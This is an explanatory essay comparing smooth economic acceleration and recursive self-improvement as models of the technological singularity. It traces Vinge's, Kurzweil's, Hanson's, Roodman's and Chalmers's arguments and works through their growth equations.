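# Smooth acceleration and recursive self-improvement as models of the technological singularity

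## What the technological singularity is and where it was debated

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes the world faster, or more strangely, than people can follow. Two competing models describe how this could happen. In smooth acceleration, progress speeds up across a whole society through the work of many people, firms and machines, rather than through a single invention. In recursive self-improvement, a machine becomes good enough at designing machines to improve itself, and the improved version is then even better at designing them. Supporters of both models call what they expect "the singularity", which has caused a good deal of confusion.

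### Vinge's essay and its two claims

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the term "technological singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

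Vinge saw four routes to that point. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people; large networks, together with their users, might wake up as one superhuman entity; a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and he based his estimate of the date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

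Vinge based his expectation of a break on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals, and would build still more intelligent machines in even less time. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had described this runaway process in 1965. The word "singularity" had appeared earlier, in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity, and thought that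 without them the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

He also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected criticisms of Vinge's essay. In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past."

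Neither claim is about speed. Vinge expected a very fast transition and hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer, but he treated speed as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and left it out of the definition. He also didn't think that anything would become infinite. He borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. Either smooth acceleration or recursive self-improvement could therefore produce a singularity in Vinge's sense, provided that it led to superhuman minds.

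### One word, several claims

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who commented on the essay for Hanson, pointed out that "singularity" could mean at least three different things: Verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; Superintelligence, the creation of artificial intelligence above the human level; and Unpredictability, a point beyond which people can foresee nothing except perhaps what follows from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. If the fast change and the superintelligence arrived but the future turned out to be partly foreseeable, either there was no singularity, or there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom granted that this was a question about words, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

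In an earlier email exchange, Bostrom (1997) had objected to Unpredictability as a definition because it makes the singularity relative to the observer. The singularity would not occur for anyone who came up with one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however extreme the change seemed in every other respect.

Nine years later, in 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known classification of views of the singularity. His essay, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded, identified three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

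The school Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that minds better than human will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart yourself. The third school, the Intelligence Explosion of Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop becomes a runaway process,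 in which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until minds far beyond the human level reach physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the three strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the strong Event Horizon, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong Intelligence Explosion, in which the old curve breaks as soon as the researchers think at the speed of transistors. This seems right, and it means that evidence for one strong claim can count against another. A long, unbroken exponential trend supports Kurzweil's method, but if it continued after machines had taken over the research, it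 would be evidence against Yudkowsky's.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. A few are very different from those above. One, which he traced to the Extropian FAQ among other places, defines the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and starts to slow down. In another, progress becomes infinite in finite time, which few if any people think plausible. Sandberg also distinguished local versions, in which one entity or a small group takes off, from global ones, in which the whole economy does.

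The term is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was making a claim about accelerating change. Someone who uses "singularity" to mean a machine outpacing its makers could accept everything Altman described and still say that no singularity has begun.

### The two models defined

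In the smooth acceleration model, growth speeds up through many contributions across society, with no sudden jump caused by a single system. In recursive self-improvement, a system uses its abilities to improve those same abilities, so each gain helps produce the next. If each round of gains came faster than the last, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine ability.

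Both smooth acceleration and recursive self-improvement involve feedback. Better computers help engineers design better computers, and also better microscopes, which help to make better chips. Hanson's blog post *Fund UberTool?* describes this as a graph of tools that aid one another, with cycles in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. Such cycles have always contributed to growth.

The two models differ in where the feedback loop runs and how strong it is. In smooth acceleration, the loop runs through the whole economy. A gain in one place has to reach other people, who build on it at their own pace, and nobody owns the entire loop. In recursive self-improvement, most of the loop is inside one system or project, which can keep its gains and reuse them at once. Some cases fall in between, such as a company whose AI does much of its AI research but which still depends on outside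 suppliers for chips and power.

The strength of a self-improvement loop can be measured by how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average. If the number is a half, a first success leads to one more improvement in total (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on) and the process dies out. At 0.9 the total is nine more, and at Yudkowsky's figure of one or above, it has no limit. A loop can therefore exist and still die out. Yudkowsky (1998) allowed for this in *Singularity Analysis*, where he said that an AI that improves its own code gets stuck wherever extra intelligence produces too little extra efficiency to keep the reaction going.

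Growth can be gradual even if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. If every round of improvement takes a year and each improvement yields 1.1 more, growth is a steady ten per cent a year. An explosion also requires the rounds to get shorter.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whereas in hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Both curves in the table start at 1 and take two years to double for the first time. In the right-hand column, each further doubling takes half as long as the one before.

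| Size of the quantity | Years elapsed, doubling every two years | Years elapsed, doubling time halves each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The times in the right-hand column never exceed four years. About a day and a half remains before that limit at the tenth doubling, and about two minutes at the twentieth, when the quantity has grown a millionfold. The exponential quantity takes forty years to grow that much and never becomes infinite.

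One equation covers both cases. Sandberg writes the growth of knowledge X as

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the making of more. If φ is exactly 1, X grows by a fixed percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as X rises. If φ is above 1, the percentage climbs and X goes to infinity at a finite date. The right-hand column of the table is the case φ = 2. The excess over 1 need not be large. With φ at 1.1 and the same two-year start, each doubling takes only about seven per cent less time than the last, which in the early years would be hard to tell from an exponential, and yet the formula still blows up after some thirty years.

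Sandberg thinks a growth formula that reaches infinity at a specific date can fit real growth well for a time, then stop applying because of something it leaves out. The pattern of growth has to change before that date.

The shape of a growth curve is also weak evidence about whether the feedback loop runs through a whole population or economy or inside a self-improving machine. Kurzweil's smooth curves are typically exponential, and Yudkowsky's runaway suggests something hyperbolic. But Sandberg reviews several models of whole populations and economies that produce hyperbolic growth without a self-improving machine, and a self-improving machine whose returns fall off quickly enough would not even achieve exponential growth.

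### Where the argument took place

Much of this was first argued on the Extropians email list, which belonged to a libertarian movement. *The Extropian Creed* describes the movement as a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form. *A double feature on the extropians* names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members. It also names Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, who have each been suspected of inventing Bitcoin. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) remembered the list at its height as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", and said there were repeated complaints that they spent too little time on what to do now.

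Nobody archived the early posts to the extropians mailing list, which at first admitted only paying members, who could not pass posts on. Yudkowsky (1999), who learned this from another member, compared the loss to the burning of a great library. Wei Dai explained in a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity* that he had put an archive covering 1996 to 2003 back online. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* pointed out a gap of about a year and a half between the end of that archive and the start of the one for the list's modern version.

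A second list, SL4, opened on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. Its subjects were superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival, and Yudkowsky, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, warned newcomers that advanced topics were preferred to repeating the basics. Many of the same people took part. Bostrom announced on SL4 that he had finished an essay on how evolution might go wrong in the future, and Wilson (2004) replied that it covered much of what he had been trying to say. By 2008 the main discussion had moved to the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length.

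The most organised attempt to test the idea came ten years before that. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point for long, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the philosopher Max More and the novelist David Brin. Yudkowsky, at least, was limited to 1,500 words. Vinge answered each commenter, and an open debate ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, was invited but did not comment, and neither did Minsky, Drexler or the roboticist Hans Moravec. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted a selection in *The Transhumanist Reader*, which included eight of the thirteen commenters but not Yudkowsky.

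Hanson was disappointed, and on 16 September he told the list that he had been wrong to expect a concept specific enough to keep a discussion focused. He now thought that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. In Hanson's view, Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and Vinge was not willing to defend them. This is a little unfair to Vinge, who had given brief reasons for both.

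The debate has another limitation, which Vinge noticed at the time. In his earlier conversations, the most common objection had been that nobody could build a machine equal to a human mind. Hanson's commenters mostly didn't raise that objection and instead disputed Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. They already took machine intelligence seriously, so the lists record their disagreements with one another much better than the objections an outsider would have made to all of them.

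## Smooth acceleration: the argument from long-run growth

The argument for smooth acceleration is based on economic history and does not depend on a theory of intelligence. Growth in the world's population and output has sped up over thousands of years. Whatever caused this is still operating, so growth will keep speeding up until the world changes faster than people can follow.

It is hard to dispute that economic growth has sped up over the very long run. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. The later steps of the argument are weaker. They require identifying the causes of the acceleration, showing that those causes persist, and choosing a curve to extrapolate. The choice of curve matters because quite different curves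 fit the past tolerably well but diverge within a few decades of the present.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's version is the best known. In February 2001 a member of the Extropians list reposted Kurzweil's précis of *The Singularity is Near*, a book he was still writing. In it Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the law to everything from the first cells to microchips. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a process such as computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows.

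Any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a different one takes over. His example is the shrinking of transistors on a chip. On a graph, each paradigm traces an S, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The long-run curve is a stack of these S-curves, each starting to climb as the one below it levels off.

Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line, and the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covered only the fifth paradigm in this series, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's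 law to end by 2019 but the growth of computing to continue.

He also claimed, much more broadly, that the pace of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade. He therefore expected a century of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, in the next 25 years, and about 20,000 years' worth in the twenty-first century. These totals are right if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches at its end. If the pace rises continuously, the century of progress takes thirty years and the total is nearer 15,000, which barely weakens his argument. In his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still predicts, as he has for many years, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

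Computing speed per dollar can be measured, but there is no unit for "technical progress as a whole." Kurzweil wrote that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the entire nineteenth, but a different judge could count advancement differently. John Clark, an Extropian who expected a singularity, remarked in 1998 that an opponent should argue the reverse, that even in advanced countries daily life changed more between 1899 and 1949 than in the half-century after. Kurzweil's law also gives no reason why the next paradigm must arrive on time. It generalizes from cases where one did, and in computing there were only five paradigms.

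### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output does have a unit. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started from economist Brad De Long's history of world output and replaced its oldest population figures with newer estimates, which gave him 54 data points going back two million years. He fitted a short series of exponentials to the data rather than one accelerating curve. In each "growth mode" the economy doubles at a constant interval, until a much faster mode takes over.

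His preferred version has three modes, and he put the growth of animal brains before them for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
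| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The date and doubling time for industry look odd, since the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. They follow from how he joined the modes. If x and y are the outputs of an old and a new mode, he combined them as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where the power a sets how abrupt the change is. A large a gives a sudden switch to the faster mode, a = 1 is simple addition, and an a close to zero gives a very slow blend. The best fit put a at 2.4 for the move to farming and at 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one displaced the other, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming. On this reading the world in 2000 was still in the middle of a long transition and had not reached industry's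 full speed.

Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the earlier speed-ups of 250, 150 and 140 gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.4 weeks. Hanson, who rounded less, has 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's estimates of when the next mode will arrive depend on how he measures the length of a mode. If industry multiplies output by about as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as the growth in brain size did, the next mode arrives in 2072. Hanson also counted only the doublings of each mode's own term while it was the largest, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. He concluded that a transition within the next century was likely. In his worked illustration, the new mode first has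 a noticeable effect in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. Under this model, the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson's message to the Extropians list in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. By May 2000 he was writing of weeks, and a later version of his paper has "days, not years". The forecast is based on three speed-ups, one of which starts from brain size rather than output.

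Hanson tested the method by fitting his models only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the industrial transition around 2060, but it got industry's doubling time almost exactly right. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than transition dates.

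The years since 2000 are a harsher test of Hanson's preferred model. At the midpoint of a transition, his formula gives the average of the old and new growth rates, which for 2020 means a doubling time of about twelve and a half years. In Roodman's figures, the actual doubling time was nineteen years. These figures are not strictly comparable with De Long's, which include an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Continuing that allowance at the same pace would shorten the doubling time to sixteen years, still longer than the formula gives. Growth has not sped up towards the industrial rate that the model implies, and Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of weeks starts from that rate.

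### What could start another mode

Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy did not start growing faster earlier is that a new growth mode needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode may exist on a small scale long before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Most fast-growing sectors slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match.

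Hanson examined what that would take in a separate paper from June 1998. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, and many enthusiasts expected the economy to follow. In Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) he treated this as a question of supply and demand for capital, by which he meant anything that helps to make what people want, skills included. Technology creates projects to invest in. Investors must be paid to wait, since people prefer having things now, and paid more if they expect to be richer later. Combining his equations gives the total return at which investors will devote a share s of all capital to making more capital:

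A = (p − an) / (i − as)

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3 per cent a year), n is population growth, a is risk aversion (about 1), and i is the fraction of a project's return that the investor keeps. While s is small, better technology mostly raises saving and barely changes the rate of return. As s approaches i/a, the denominator approaches zero, and returns and growth can become enormous.

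Hanson assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors keep half of the return, which puts the critical value of s at 50 per cent. He estimated that s was 7 per cent in 1750, 17 in 1825, 25 in 1905 and 34 in 1995. If s kept rising at its average pace from 1905 to 1995, it would reach 50 per cent after another 160 years, close to his forecast of a century and a half.

Hanson doubted that any single technology could bring fast growth much sooner than his forecast. It would have to raise the return on the worst project still being funded, and so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital at once. Any kind it failed to improve would become a bottleneck. Even free electricity generation would change little in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for electricity goes to transporting it. The accumulated effect of all new technologies might still bring fast growth. This argument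 gives smooth acceleration a mechanism, which Kurzweil's law lacks. But the forecast rests on four historical estimates, and Hanson called the one for 1750 very crude. The forecast also puts fast growth about a century later than his message to the Extropians in the same month, which had suggested about fifty years.

Hanson's *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, dated 27 September 1998, called his extrapolation from past growth modes the strongest case he knew for "something like a 'singularity'". Eleven days earlier, he had complained to the list that Vinge's concept was too vague to debate. He gave the extrapolation substantial credence but thought it left a lot of uncertainty. Hal Finney had just objected that it was hard to believe in another speed-up without a model of why one should occur. Hanson agreed that a model would help, and sketched one. In his model, growth is now limited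 by how fast the labour force can grow. Uploads or AIs would remove that limit, since people can manufacture them. Growth would then depend on how quickly labour could be made more productive. If that were done mainly through better computers, the economy might grow at the pace of computer hardware.

The argument still relies on past jumps in growth as the reason to expect another, but the sketch attributes the next one to machine labour, which played no part in the earlier ones.

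### Smooth curves that reach infinity

Hanson's exponential modes never reach infinity, and neither does Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate itself grows. Kurzweil said that growth would stay finite and only look like a rupture to unaided humans. Others who fitted curves to the same history got one that reaches infinity in finite time.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. Roodman writes their equation as

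dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

This is Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge again, with 1+B in place of φ, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above zero. Von Foerster's group had reason to expect B to be above zero, because people copy one another's inventions and a larger population has more inventions to copy. Plain exponential growth leaves out this effect, since two separate populations that each grow by one per cent a year also grow by one per cent when added together.

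Their date was Friday, 13 November 2026. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The published margin of error was five and a half years either way. Under the formula, population would double in about half the time remaining before the date, which was about thirty years in 1960 and five in 2016. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) shows that actual population followed the formula until the 1990s, even though the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out.

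According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster never believed the population would become infinite and expected some regulating mechanism to hold it down. The curve had to fail in any case, partly because a population cannot do much more than double each generation even with unlimited food, as Scott Alexander notes in his essay on the subject (reposted as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*).

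In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years. He assumed that for most of history extra output went into feeding more people, so income per head stayed near subsistence and population could serve as a proxy for technology. Roodman reports that one of Kremer's estimates of B, using data up to 1960, was 1.22. At that value, doubling the population more than doubles its growth rate.

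Roodman modeled economic output as subject to random shocks at every moment, so the fitted model gives a range of possible histories and futures. In his preferred estimate, which uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Most of history falls close to the middle of the model's predicted range. Under this estimate, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about one in 10^69.

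That absurd confidence is conditional on the model, which Roodman reports fits poorly in two periods. Growth was faster than it predicts during the industrial revolution, and has fallen further and further below its predictions since 1960. The predicted date also changes as data are added. The median explosion date is 2031 with data through 2000, and 2047 with data through 2019. Hanson had also fitted a hyperbola to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004. His exponentials fitted much better, with an average error below 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the hyperbola. But a closer fit was to be expected, because they had eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has about three.

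The early data are also poor. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. Population estimates for 10,000 BC could be wrong by 100 per cent. Still, when he scaled the old figures up or down to reflect this, the median date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. The recent slowdown is a bigger problem for the curve than errors in the early data.

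Roodman defends his model by arguing that standard growth theory produces steady growth only because it assumes that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. In one of his simulations, a starting value of 0.03117 for most of the inputs led to an explosion around the year 1800, while 0.03107 led to permanent poverty. He does not expect infinite output, which physics rules out. When he added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, output shot upwards and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a large increase in output.

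A growth curve can be smooth and still have a singularity. If growth followed a hyperbola, people would see it rise a little each year and could not point to the moment when the runaway began. Hanson's history of growth never goes to infinity, but it has sharp turns, and the next one would transform the economy within six years without any single machine being responsible. "Smooth" in smooth acceleration therefore means only that no one system causes a break, however abrupt the change might be.

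### Objections to extending the curve

Hyperbolic growth depended on a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, more ideas raised output, and more output fed more people. The last step no longer holds, because people in richer societies have fewer children. Roodman cites a fall from 4.97 births per woman worldwide in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the old causes persist. Hanson's answer would be uploads and AIs, which an economy can multiply by spending money on them. More output would then mean more minds again, restoring the feedback behind the historical curve, but only if machines can do the work of researchers.

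Growth in the richest countries also shows little sign of accelerating. Output per head in the United States has risen very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year. Some economists think that even constant percentage growth overstates the trend. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) studied total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, and found that it rises by constant amounts. If productivity rises by one point a year, it grows by one per cent when its level is 100, but by only half a per cent when its level is 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts also fit it.

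Supporters of growth modes could reply that Philippon also found rare jumps, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly additions became larger. Long steady stretches with occasional jumps are roughly what Hanson described, so recent steady growth is evidence neither for nor against another jump.

Alexander Chislenko, commenting on Vinge's essay for Hanson's 1998 collection, objected to how people choose which trends to extrapolate. People first tracked population, which followed a hyperbola for a while. When it slowed, they turned to energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought this was natural, because the quantity about to peak is always the one growing most impressively, and all of history then looks like preparation for it. He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every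 five years.

Hanson and Roodman are open to this charge, since both turned to output after population had stopped following its curve. Hanson's reason for the switch does not depend on the result. While most people lived near subsistence, greater ability led to more people, but in the last century or two it has led to more wealth instead. That is a fair reply, but output has since fallen behind its hyperbola too. Kurzweil can answer that he follows computation through five technologies and so does not depend on any one of them. But he chose computation in 2001, when it was the fastest-growing measure available.

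Sandberg, writing for the same collection, argued that what drives a growth process can change. Population growth slowed because parents began to expect their children to survive, pensions replaced support from children, and ideas about family planning and women's education spread. He expected the same of Moore's law, which depended on the industry's own expectations and on software that used up whatever hardware was available. If the next kind of chip came ten years late, companies might write more efficient programs or use many processors in parallel, and by the time the chip was ready the industry might have moved in another direction. Kurzweil would call this a paradigm shift. He and Sandberg disagree about whether growth must keep its old pace after such a shift, and in the population example it slowed.

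A third picture appeared on SL4 in January 2002, when Broderick (2002), in *Paths to the Singularity*, reposted an essay Dan Clemmensen had written in April 1996. Clemmensen described progress as exponential most of the time, with occasional thresholds, such as the printing press and the computer, that raise the rate. He offered this as an analogy, not "even a non-rigorous mathematical model". It resembles Hanson's growth modes without the data. Clemmensen then added a last threshold that lets whoever crosses it produce further thresholds in rapid succession. He expected it to come from people working with computers on the internet. Together they would form an entity slightly more inventive than the cleverest human, which would rewrite its own software and make full use of every machine it could reach within a few hours. In Hanson's data, by contrast, each speed-up led to a long period of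 steady growth instead of immediately setting off the next.

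## Recursive self-improvement: the argument from feedback

Clemmensen's entity would rewrite its own software and so become better at rewriting it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) had already set out the reasoning behind this idea in three sentences.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He expected such a machine before the end of the twentieth century and guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural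 circuitry". The date was wrong, but today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks.

Good did not explain why a machine that designs better than people do could design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the reasoning. People built the first machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. If it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. The second machine is in turn a better designer than the first, and so on.

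Even with this step added, the argument yields only a series of machines, each better than the last. It gives no reason to think the improvements will be large or quick.

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, therefore rebuilt the argument so that a critic could attack its premises one at a time:

1. Before long there will be AI, by which he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
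2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

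Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

His case for the second premise depends on how people build the AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

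Max More had questioned this premise in Hanson's 1998 collection. He had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, and he found it curious that most people who heard Vinge's idea doubted this part but accepted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not managed to use it to produce anything smarter. A machine that thought like a person, only faster, would still have a limited imagination, lose its way in long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for the results of experiments. He thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

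The idea of an extendible method addresses part of this objection. Programmers routinely copy software, change one part and run it again to see whether it works better, which nobody can do with a cognitive scientist's brain. More's point about waiting for experiments still holds, because training a large AI system is a slow experiment.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this thesis is probably the best target for opponents. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish. In his example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would keep improving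 forever, but their total gain would be only about 21 per cent.

However, if a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis has to hold for only those hundred steps. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, which many researchers doubt it is. It requires only some ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

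### Recursive Moore's Law

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument for a speed explosion in 1985. Yudkowsky posted a very short version of the argument to the Extropians list in November 1996, after Hanson had objected that each increase in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that smarter beings would take longer to achieve it.

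Yudkowsky called his answer "recursive Moore's Law". Computing power doubles every two years. Suppose that the researchers who achieve this are themselves computer programs. Computing power then doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years' worth of thinking by the researchers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' thinking in one year, and the two years' thinking after that in six months:

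2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

This is hyperbolic growth, and computing power becomes infinite four years after the machines reach human level. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously, without waiting for each full doubling, the formula would reach infinity after about 2.9 years.

Yudkowsky thought this speedup would outpace the growing difficulty of any task, however quickly it grew. But the sum of four years assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which Hanson had questioned. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, the faster researchers would still need two years for each one. The sum would then be 2 + 2 + 2 and so on, which is the ordinary Moore's Law.

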